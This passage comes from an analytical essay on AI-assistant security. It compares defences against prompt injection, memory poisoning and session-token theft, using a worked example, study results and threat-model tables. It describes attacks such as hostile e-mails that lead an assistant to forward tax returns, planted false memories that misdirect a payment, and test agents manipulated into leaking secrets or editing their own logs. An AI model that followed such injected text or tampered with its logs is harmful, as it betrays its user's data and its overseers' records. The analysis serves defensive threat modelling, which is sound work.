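| DRIFT (limits on actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score against the standard attack was therefore weak evidence of how well it would do against an attacker who adapts. PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the agents' success at ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

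### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A developer can also assume that the model will be fooled and limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The designs apply this rule to different degrees.

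| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't do work that depends on what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Hostile text can still change what a planned e-mail says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A hostile document can get itself counted as an invoice |
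| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text; a second model reads it and has no tools | The second model can still return a wrong value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Hostile text can still change the content the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It covers hostile text in the request, not in retrieved documents |

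In the dual LLM pattern, the second model can put a value such as an e-mail address in a variable that the planning model can use but not read. For example, the planning model can have the software send a message to the address in the variable.

With plan-then-execute, Maya's request for a summary of the morning's e-mail would produce a plan to read the inbox and write an answer. Forwarding tax returns isn't in the plan, so the hostile e-mail couldn't cause it, though the e-mail could still make the summary false. The plan wouldn't have saved her refund either, because she asked the assistant to look up the building firm's account and pay it, and the wrong account number would pass through as ordinary data.

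CaMeL, a system built on the dual LLM idea, gave the best overall protection of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested. It also reduced the agents' ordinary usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models. DRIFT reduced usefulness by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points, though some of the researchers who ran the tests also developed ROPE.

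How well a defence works depends heavily on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues separate requests that name the action, such as paying a particular bill, from requests that leave the action to whatever the agent reads, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attacks succeeded in 54.2 per cent of the open-ended tasks and 17.3 per cent of the fully specified ones. A hostile entry on a to-do list doesn't have to look like an instruction to the model, because the user has already asked the agent to do everything on the list.

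DRIFT, Progent and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of task. On open-ended tasks, DRIFT and Progent do this partly by allowing only read-only tools. If Maya asked her assistant to deal with her inbox, such a system would protect her largely by leaving much of the work undone.

### Least privilege and limits on where data can go

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the permissions its task requires. Progent applies this by limiting the agent's tool calls to what the user's request needs. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent and 52.4 per cent with no defence. An attack that stays within the permitted tools can still work, and Maya has to give the assistant access to tax returns if she wants help with them.

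Limits on where data can go act at the last step. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses*, the only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. A program can look for a known password fairly easily, but it would have more trouble recognising a paraphrase of a client's finances. Such a check also doesn't stop an attack that only makes the answer false.

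Alternatively, the software can ask Maya before it sends anything to a new address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so this protection gets weaker the more often the software asks.

Few tests of defences outside the model have so far used attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the attack success rate against one such defence stayed low, at 4.2 per cent before the attacker adapted and 2.6 per cent after. The result is preliminary and comes from only three runs.

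### Agents compared with operating systems

An operating system has to stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing e-mail. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) argues that developers should see the model as that user. The software around the model then acts as the system's core, enforcing the limits whatever an attacker gets the model to attempt.

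In May 2026 they reported 16 attacks on four agents that people run on their own machines:

- OpenClaw, with its default settings;
- IronClaw, a rewrite of the same idea that puts security first;
- Nanobot, which keeps its code as small as possible;
- NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The attacker could send the agent messages or supply an add-on skill, but had no access to the machine or its files. The researchers monitored the operating system to check whether each attack had happened, and restored a clean copy of the machine before every test. They counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials. The main tests used an open model, Qwen 3.5. The table leaves out attacks that didn't apply to an agent, for example because the agent lacked the relevant feature.

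| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing, which limits the files and settings within reach | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
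| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks that succeeded | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing worked well where the agents used it, but it failed on details, such as a configuration file that IronClaw's agent could still change. All four agents disclosed one user's secret to another user and sent messages to strangers on request.

One attack poisoned an agent's memory without going through the model. A script inside a skill overwrote the memory file, and this worked on all three agents it applied to. A check that inspects only what the model decides to save would have missed it.

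The scores make OpenClaw look worse than they should, because in 11 of the 16 attacks the attacker was a person messaging the agent, and OpenClaw's threat model excludes hostile co-users. The choice of model also mattered more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. When they switched to GPT-5.5 and reused the attacks unchanged, only 5 of the 16 worked on OpenClaw. IronClaw's total fell only from 7 to 6, which fits their conclusion better. The study can't show how any of these agents would fare after a compromise, because its attacker never had access to the machine.

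### Checking what goes into memory

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences against memory poisoning into those that act before the assistant saves a record, when it retrieves one, and just before a record affects a decision.

Asking Maya to confirm each new memory would stop the assistant from saving one without her knowledge. She might well have refused a new bank account that no client had told her about. But Dash and colleagues describe hostile text that makes the assistant save a memory when the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes", so if the confirmation were inside the chat, Maya could approve a note she never saw. A separate window showing the exact text would be safer, at least until she got used to approving notes without reading them.

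Microsoft automates the check in 365 Copilot. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them before anything enters memory, and a second check compares each explicit save with what the user asked for. Microsoft also recommends enforcing the boundaries around memory in software outside the model, and assessing each memory again when the assistant retrieves it. It gives no figures for how well these defences work.

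False facts planted in an assistant's memory are hard to defend against. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory system made by the author's own company, by adding 360 plainly worded false memories, such as a wrong number of Spotify playlists, to a standard test of 120 questions. The false memories made up 1.2 per cent of the memory store, and accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent. Aegis's screening had caught 83 per cent of indirect injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories, which contained no instructions to detect.

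### Recording where each memory came from

If screening can't recognise a false fact, the system can at least record how the fact arrived. Aegis labels text from web pages and tools as untrusted and the user's own conversations as internal. It then ranks memories by a weighted sum, mainly of similarity to the question and trust in the source. With $w_s$ for the weight on similarity, $w_t$ for the weight on trust and $\Delta\tau$ for the difference in trust, an untrusted memory still comes out ahead if its advantage in similarity satisfies

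$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} > \frac{w_t \, \Delta\tau}{w_s}$$

At the product's default settings, the threshold was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories used the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. This was above the threshold, so the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then increased the weight on trust, which raised the threshold to 0.544 and brought accuracy to 47.5 per cent.

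With the stronger setting, accuracy fell from 86 to 4 per cent when nobody was attacking and the true answers came from untrusted sources, because the system never retrieved those answers. Maya's clients e-mail her their new addresses, and a system tuned this way would fail to retrieve the real addresses as well as the forged ones. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of untrusted records in each search instead, but hasn't built or tested such a cap. The work is a preprint by the product's maker, though a maker has little reason to invent results this unflattering.

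A label also has to stay attached when the assistant rewrites the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can save a summary of an untrusted page without recording the source, so that the note looks like the agent's own work. It proposes tying a record's authority to its original source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) finds that a system which judges trust from the text itself gives high scores to false claims that are stated confidently. It proposes using the lower of the source's score and the content's score, and carrying that score through later summaries.

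*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that checking where records came from cut successful injections from about 80 per cent to zero in its own system. But the check also scores how much a record reads like an instruction, and it admits outside information that doesn't read like one. Maya's false note contained no instruction, so it might have passed.

### Expiry and rollback

Expiry limits how long a false memory can do harm. The method in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* gradually lowers trust in older entries. That wouldn't have helped Maya, whose false note was three weeks old and probably newer than the genuine record of the firm's account.

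Rollback restores the memory to an earlier state. Karunanidhi logged an identifier for every false memory, so exactly those records could be removed. The test was easier because the tester already knew which memories were false. Maya would need a log that links each note to its source document, and someone would still have to notice the first wrong note.

### Making stolen access less useful

Microsoft encrypts Copilot's memories at rest. This protects the data if someone copies the disk, but it does little against an intruder who has a live session, because the service decrypts the records for anyone who presents a valid token.

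Binding a session to a device prevents a thief from using a copied cookie elsewhere for long. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains how Chrome does this. At login, the computer's security chip creates a private key that nobody can export. The website issues only short-lived cookies, and to get each new one, Chrome has to prove that it holds the key. A thief without the key loses access when the copied cookie expires.

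On 28 May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that DBSC was generally available in Chrome on Windows and on by default for Workspace customers. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no number.

W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), describes attacks that the method doesn't prevent. Malware still on Maya's laptop can use her session there, because the chip will sign for any program running under her user account. Malware that interferes with the browser when she logs in can bind the session to a key the attacker controls. If she signs in to one site through her account at another, malware may be able to open a new session without a password. Google is working on that last problem.

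Websites also have to add support for the feature, so it protects Maya's chats only if her assistant's provider has done so. It covers browser cookies but not the keys in an assistant's configuration files or the tokens in desktop apps. Still, a thief who has to work through her laptop is easier to catch than one who can work from anywhere.

Short sessions limit other stolen tokens too, unless the thief also has the refresh token.

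Renewed login requires a password or fingerprint before users can see sensitive records, as in Microsoft's reworked Recall, so a thief can't read them with a stolen token alone. Malware can still get them by waiting until Maya has confirmed her identity. The extra login must also protect the assistant's answers, because otherwise the thief can skip the memory page and ask the assistant what it remembers.

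Keeping less data limits thefts by hostile tools as well as by token thieves, at the cost of an assistant that forgets.

Alerts on bulk reading could stop a large theft partway through. But the audit record that Microsoft describes for Copilot's memory shows updates, so it would not reveal a thief who only reads. Microsoft's own principles also call for records of access attempts. On a laptop, the normal work of coding agents would trigger many false alarms, and a thief who reads Maya's forty client notes over a week might never trigger an alert.

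### The defences side by side

Each mark below rates a defence against one class alone, so both columns apply to a thief who steals a token and then plants a memory. "Stops" means that the defence completely removes a precondition of the attack. The marks are judgements based on how each defence works and on the tests above, because nobody has run all of these defences against all four kinds of attack.

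| Defence | Post-compromise extraction | Prompt injection | Memory poisoning | Memory extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against untrusted instructions | No effect: the thief doesn't mislead the model | Reduces: fewer attempts work | Reduces: covers planted commands, not planted facts | Reduces: hostile tools fail more often, but ordinary questions still reveal things |
| Keeping untrusted text away from decisions | No effect: the thief's requests count as the user's | Reduces: hostile text can't add actions but can alter content | Reduces: hostile text can't order a save, but a false fact can be part of one | Reduces: a tool's reply can't trigger new calls |
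| Least privilege | Reduces: the assistant can fetch less for the thief | Reduces: fewer actions to misuse | Reduces: a false record affects fewer tools | Reduces: fewer tools can carry records out |
| Limits on where data can go | No effect: the thief reads it on screen | Reduces: blocks some leaks, not false answers | Reduces: blocks planted orders to send data, not false facts | Reduces: an approved tool still receives data |
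| Confirmed memory writes | No effect: reading saves nothing | No effect: the attack can act at once | Reduces: the user may approve a plausible lie | No effect: the records already exist |
| Record of each memory's origin | No effect: the thief wants genuine records | No effect: the attack needs no stored record | Reduces: lowers trust in outside text, including true text | No effect: the records are genuine |
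| Logs and rollback of memory | No effect: the thief keeps the copies | No effect: can't recall a sent message | Reduces: prevents further use of the record | No effect: the attacker keeps the copies |
| Encryption at rest | Reduces: protects a locked disk, not a live session | No effect: the assistant reads decrypted data | No effect: the assistant does the writing | No effect: the assistant does the reading |
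| Device-bound sessions | Reduces: a copied cookie soon fails, but malware on the device still works | No effect: the attacker has no cookie | No effect: the attacker has no cookie | No effect: the attacker has no cookie |
| Short sessions | Reduces: less time to read | No effect: the user's own session is enough | No effect: the record outlasts the session | No effect: the user's own session is enough |
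| Renewed login before memory is shown | Reduces: a token alone isn't enough | No effect: the user has logged in | No effect: the user has logged in | No effect: the user has logged in |
| Alerts on bulk reading | Reduces: slow reading escapes them | No effect: two files aren't bulk | No effect: the attack reads nothing | Reduces: many varied searches may stand out |
| Separate memory for each user | No effect: the thief uses the victim's account | No effect: the text reaches the victim's own session | Reduces: stops other users, not documents | Reduces: stops other users, not tools or correspondents |
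| No stored memories or old chats | Reduces: connected accounts stay readable | Reduces: less to leak | Stops: nothing carries over to later sessions | Stops: there are no records to disclose |

### Finding and repairing the damage

Maya may notice only that something has gone wrong, so she should save copies of the logs before deleting anything. The table lists what to look for and what to do in each case.

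| What happened | Logs that show it | What to revoke | What to delete | What cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief read her chats with a stolen token | The list of active sessions, login records and any questions the thief left in her history | Her sessions, and the tokens for every connected service | The malware, before she logs in again | The thief keeps the copies |
| A hostile e-mail sent out two tax returns | The record of tool calls and her sent mail | Nothing, unless the assistant also sent a password or token | The e-mail, and anything the assistant saved while reading it | The returns have left |
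| A document planted a false bank account | The log of memory updates and the payment record | Nothing, because the attacker has no access | The note, and later records based on it | The payment, unless the bank can recover it |
| A connected tool extracted her client notes | What the assistant sent to the tool in each call | The tool's connection and any token it received | Any instruction the tool left in memory | The tool's maker keeps the notes |

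The false note takes the most work to remove. If Maya restores the assistant's memory from a copy made before she opened the document, she also loses three weeks of genuine notes. She can avoid that by deleting individual records, if she can trace them. Microsoft's customers can search Copilot's memory data and remove items with the compliance tools they already use for e-mail. Microsoft describes a full trail, from the source document through the saved memory to later answers, as a goal. Without such a trail, Maya would have to check the bank details of all forty clients by phone.

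Her clients need a warning in three of the four cases. The exception is the false refund, which concerns only the building firm.

All of this depends on logs the attacker couldn't change. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, an attacker who could only message the agent got it to alter its own log on three of the four systems. They recommend logs that only the surrounding software can write to and that nobody can edit afterwards. For an assistant run at home, such as OpenClaw, a copy of the log on another machine would serve the same purpose, as long as the assistant can't access it.

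## The argument for separate entries in a threat model, and the objections

Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions does nothing about a thief who has Maya's session token. Binding her session to her laptop does nothing about a hostile e-mail. A threat model with one entry for "the assistant leaks client data" has nowhere to record that difference. The argument for separate entries runs as follows:

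1. Post-compromise data extraction, prompt injection and memory poisoning have different preconditions.
2. A defence works by removing a precondition.
3. So a defence against one class can leave another untouched.
4. A threat model that merges the classes hides that gap.
5. So a threat model should list them separately.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is a claim about how people use threat models, so it needs its own evidence.

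### How well the premises hold

The best evidence for the first premise comes from researchers' starting assumptions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* studies memory poisoning assuming that user accounts are secure and that nobody can tamper with the memory store from outside. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, the attacker is an ordinary user who can't read or write the memory directly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) covers attackers who manipulate an agent's inputs and who typically can't see other users' stored data. The token thief breaks the assumption that accounts are secure, so a defence that does well in a study that makes this assumption hasn't been tested against the thief.

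Prompt injection and memory poisoning are harder to separate, because both usually require a hostile document to reach the context window first. Poisoning also requires the assistant to save something and retrieve it later. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, classifies an attack as memory poisoning only if it could not work without the poisoned memory and the memory does more than deliver instructions. Maya's false refund passes that test, since the attacker had been gone for three weeks when she asked for the payment. But a filter that kept the stranger's document from reaching the assistant would have prevented both the refund and any immediate injection.

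The second premise is too strong, because most defences only make an attack less likely or less damaging. More accurately, a defence lowers one or more of the factors that make up the expected loss. It also helps against another class when the two classes share those factors, as they sometimes do.

The fourth premise has the weakest support. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives attackers three positions: an outsider with no access to the system, a user with limited access of their own, and someone who can tamper with the models or tools that the agent is built from. None of these is an outsider using someone else's login, so a team that worked through them might never ask what a stolen session would reveal. However, the survey leaves this attacker out, which is not quite the same as merging them with another.

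*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) used a language model to sort 163,754 deviations in the behaviour of add-on skills into 36 categories by apparent intent. For its headline result, it merged these into two categories and counted 18.9 per cent of the deviations as adversarial. That figure includes both data theft and memory poisoning, so it doesn't show which defence is needed. The detailed labels are still available to anyone who needs them.

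Merging entries therefore does harm mainly when a team keeps only the total, for example by giving "data leaks" one score and one owner. Neither study tests whether teams that do this end up with worse defences.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Maya wants to estimate how many client records she can expect to lose in a year, either because the assistant follows a hostile document or because someone steals her session:

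$$\text{expected loss} = (d \times f \times x \times r) + (t \times R)$$

In the first term, $d$ is the number of hostile documents the assistant reads, $f$ is the chance that the model follows the instructions in one, $x$ is the chance that data then gets out, and $r$ is the number of records lost each time. In the second, $t$ is the chance that someone steals her session, and $R$ is the number of records stored.

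Suppose the assistant reads 50 hostile documents a year and follows the instructions in 2 per cent of them. If half of those cases leak data, with 20 records lost each time, the first term is 50 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 10 records. If the chance of session theft is 1 per cent and the assistant stores 2,000 records, the second term is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 records.

Her provider then releases a model that follows hostile instructions one-tenth as often. The table also shows the effect of device binding, assuming it makes theft of a usable session one-fifth as likely.

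| Change | Lost through hostile documents | Lost through a stolen session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Model follows a tenth as many | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Session theft a fifth as likely | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The provider could truthfully announce that successful injections had fallen by 90 per cent, but Maya's expected loss would have fallen by only 30 per cent, because $f$ doesn't appear in the second term. Session theft would now account for 20 of the 21 records she still expects to lose, compared with 20 of 30 before.

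With other numbers, the merged entry does little harm. If an office's assistant reads 500 hostile documents a year and its sessions have only a 0.1 per cent chance of theft, the office expects to lose 100 records through documents and 2 through a stolen session. The better model cuts the total from 102 to 12, or by 88 per cent, which is close to the reduction the provider announced. The example therefore shows only that finding out which threat is larger requires estimating both.

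The formula may also count the same record twice, and it gives a client's phone number the same weight as a tax return. It omits Maya's false refund, because she lost money but no records, so memory poisoning would need a separate term.

### Whoever controls the device already has everything

The oldest objection is that a thief with malware on Maya's laptop can do whatever she can, so the theft of her notes is a malware problem and has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft told Kupchik much the same about his attack on Copilot.

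In 2000, Microsoft published *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a list of security problems that it said no software vendor could fix, because they come from the way computers work. It told readers not to wait for a patch. The first law is that if an attacker persuades you to run their program on your computer, "it's not your computer anymore".

Browser makers still reason this way. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, puts infected machines outside the browser's threat model and cites Microsoft's laws. Code running under a user's account can change the browser's files and read anything the user owns, so the FAQ argues that no application could give a serious guarantee against it. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, by Microsoft's Edge team, takes the same position. It describes Edge's encryption of saved passwords as a deterrent and accepts that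 a determined intruder on the machine can get the passwords.

They are right about the laptop, but the law is only about the device, and the token thief can work from somewhere else. *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, Google's April 2024 announcement of device-bound sessions, notes that stolen cookies keep working after antivirus software has removed the malware. Maya could have her laptop back, in the sense the law intends, while the thief was still reading her chats.

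Google also concedes in its announcement that Chrome can't protect cookies from malware with the same access as the browser. Ackerman and colleagues say that no software on its own can reliably prevent cookies from being copied on any operating system. Google instead lets copied cookies expire, using a standard it designed with Microsoft.

The amount of control a hostile program gains has also changed over time. Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* recalls that any program on Windows 98 had full control of the computer, while Windows NT could keep programs apart unless the user ran everything as an administrator. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* now describes a computer running a hostile program as "not solely your computer anymore". The Edge team likewise excludes attacks on stored passwords only "until more defensible mitigations are put in place".

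Device binding has a weakness that AI may make worse. W3C's draft standard assumes that malware is easier to detect when it has to work on the victim's own machine. Carlini and colleagues built proofs of concept for several kinds of malware that use a language model, including one that exploits stolen web credentials on the infected device. If a model can identify what is worth taking within minutes, the malware may finish before anyone notices it. The assistant's notes make that job even faster, so AI does change an otherwise ordinary break-in.

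The objection also depends on the distinction it was meant to remove. Chromium's developers exclude infected machines from their threat model, but they ask people to report indirect prompt injections in Chrome's AI features that leak information or cause unintended actions, because these may be security issues. They therefore treat two ways of losing the same data differently. A team that agrees with both decisions still needs two entries, if only to record that one is the responsibility of whoever manages the laptops.

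The objection does limit what a threat model can promise. No entry should claim that what Maya has open stays secret while malware is running on her laptop. An entry can reasonably cover how long a copied session lasts and what the thief can still reach once the laptop is clean.

### Goals for after a breach

Cryptographers faced a version of the same objection, that it is pointless to ask what security a phone's owner has left once an attacker has copied every secret on the phone. *On Post-compromise Security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) showed that useful guarantees are still possible under some conditions. It gave the first formal definitions of these guarantees and constructed two protocols that provably meet them.

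Messaging apps such as Signal illustrate how this can work. They keep replacing the keys that encrypt a conversation. In simplified form, each new key comes from the old one and a fresh secret $z_i$ that the two phones agree on:

$$k_{i+1} = F(k_i, z_i)$$

A thief who copied $k_i$ but not the fresh secret $z_i$ can't compute $k_{i+1}$, and loses access to the conversation from then on. This doesn't help while the thief still controls the phone, because the thief can copy $z_i$ too. An attacker who can interfere with the exchange itself may also be able to keep access.

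*How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, describes post-compromise security as limiting a breach to a certain number of messages, after which the channel heals. Designers can therefore compare protocols by how quickly they heal. One that heals after two messages is better in this respect than one that takes two hundred. Cremers, Medinger and Naska examine a trade-off in Signal, which allows up to 40 sessions between the same two users. This helps when a device loses its state but weakens security. A website makes a similar trade-off when it keeps a customer's old logins valid so that the customer doesn't have to sign in again.

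Chrome's developers also set goals for after a breach, though not for an infected machine. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* covers an attacker who can run any code inside a renderer, the part of the browser that processes a web page, and lists what the rest of the browser should still protect. The developers can set these goals because the attacker doesn't control the rest of the browser.

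For an assistant, too, such goals make sense only if part of the system remains outside the thief's control. If Maya's assistant runs on a provider's servers, the malware on her laptop doesn't control those servers. The provider can end a session, ask for a fingerprint before showing her client notes, and keep a log that the thief can't edit. A threat model could therefore require that a copied session expire within an hour and that one button end every login. If the assistant and its files are all on the infected laptop, the thief controls almost everything, and the only useful goal may be to limit what the assistant stores beforehand.

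The analogy with cryptography fails for data the attacker has already taken. Post-compromise security protects future messages, but an assistant is useful because it keeps old ones readable. An attacker may therefore copy years of notes in one intrusion, and starting a new session doesn't make those copies unreadable.

It also fails for memory poisoning. A protocol can replace a key with a new random number because any random number will do. Maya's memories can't be replaced that way because they are kept for their content. Someone has to work out which note is false, and until then it survives every new login. Signal's keys change whether or not anyone suspects a thief, but much of the repair to an assistant begins only when its owner notices a problem.

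### Reading is a result, and most reported leaks come from injection

A different critic might say that reading Maya's notes is just the last step of an attack. Most published leaks from AI assistants began with injected text, so on this view data loss is a result of injection rather than a separate threat.

The claim about published leaks may well be true, but published leaks are weak evidence of how often each kind of theft happens. The promptware cases can't show this either, because Brodt and colleagues counted only attacks that begin with a prompt. Rewards probably also skew what researchers publish. Chromium's reward programme covers only security issues, which excludes attacks that start from an infected machine, and the Microsoft team behind Edge wrote its post about reports that had not met the criteria for a reward. A researcher is more likely to be paid for finding a new injection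 than for showing again that malware can open a user's files.

Criminals have no such incentive, but without a count that covers both routes, neither side can say which causes more leaks.

The critic is right that reading records is the result of an attack. The hostile tool that Gao and colleagues built could obtain the same records a token thief would read, so "Someone read the client notes" is a poor name for an entry. Post-compromise data extraction should have a separate entry because of how the attacker gets in.

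A well-known safety check shows why an attacker's route into a system matters. Willison proposed that an AI application can leak data to an attacker only if it combines exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and Brodt and colleagues adopt it as their test for data theft by promptware.

Suppose Maya turned off her assistant's access to e-mail and the web, so that it read only her own notes and could send nothing. It would pass the test because two of the three conditions would be missing, but the token thief could still log in and read every note. The test is sound for the attack it was designed for, but passing it doesn't mean Maya's notes are safe.

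### One life cycle for the whole attack

A more practical objection is that a single attack can involve several classes of threat. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) gives the example of a hostile document that misleads an agent, stays in its memory and eventually triggers an action nobody authorised. With three separate entries, three people could each handle part of that attack without any of them seeing all of it. The paper instead describes each threat by where it appears, which trust boundary it crosses and which security property it violates.

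For understanding a particular attack, following it from start to finish is better than choosing a label. It also shows where stopping one step would have stopped the rest. The worked example needs a correction for this reason. A coding agent that follows a planted file might hand over its login token, and then a hostile document causes a session theft. If $g$ is the chance that a followed document does this, and $t_0$ is the chance of theft by any other route, then roughly

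$$t = t_0 + (d \times f \times g)$$

With $t_0$ at 1 per cent and an invented 1 per cent for $g$, the chance of session theft is 0.01 + (50 × 0.02 × 0.01) = 0.02, and Maya's expected loss from stolen sessions doubles to 40 records. The better model now cuts both losses, from 10 to 1 through documents and from 40 to 22 through stolen sessions, so the total falls from 50 to 23. The original claim that the loss through stolen sessions doesn't change holds only if hostile documents never lead to stolen logins.

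But 20 of those 23 records come from thefts that involved no hostile document, and no improvement in the model can reduce that number. A life cycle covers such thefts only if it includes a starting point for them, as MITRE's catalogue does and the promptware kill chain doesn't. This isn't an error by Brodt and colleagues, who offer their chain as an aid to thinking and "not a rigid taxonomy". But a company that adopted the chain as its whole threat model would have the gap that separate entries are meant to prevent.

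The objection weakens the case for separating prompt injection from memory poisoning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* records whether an attack is a single interaction or continues over many sessions, alongside the attacker's position, knowledge and goal. A team could similarly keep one entry for hostile content, with a line underneath for anything the assistant saved. That would work for Maya if the line also covered false facts and whoever dealt with a hostile document also checked the memory. The token thief doesn't fit under that entry, because there may be no hostile content.

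### The cost of more categories

Every extra entry takes time. Microsoft warns in its newer laws, which cover managing risk, that nobody has the resources to eliminate every risk and that people find ways around security that makes their work harder. A sole practitioner with forty clients won't maintain a long threat model. A wrong label chosen in a hurry may also be worse than a vague one.

Detailed schemes do seem to go partly unused. In the study of agent skills, seven of the 36 planned categories never came up, and the language model doing the sorting used three codes outside the scheme. This is weak evidence that 36 categories are too many, because those seven kinds of behaviour may have been absent and the unplanned codes made up only 27 of 163,754 labels. Fatigue from a long form also doesn't affect a language model as it might a person, so testing whether security staff sort incidents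 better with three classes than with ten would require an experiment with people.

Microsoft advises starting with what matters most when time is short, which requires estimating each risk separately. In the worked example, Maya should spend a free afternoon on protecting her sessions, while the office that reads 500 hostile documents should first get a better model. Neither could have chosen these priorities from a combined total. Once they have made the estimates, they can cover the smaller risk in a single line.

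The objection is a good reason to keep the list short. Two attacks need separate entries only if they call for different defences or a different clean-up. Hostile e-mails and hostile calendar invitations can share an entry because Maya would respond to both in the same way. A stolen session needs its own entry, since deleting an e-mail doesn't log the thief out. A large employer may have to split that entry, because an employee's login and an agent's own login can give access to different data, and different people may have to revoke them.
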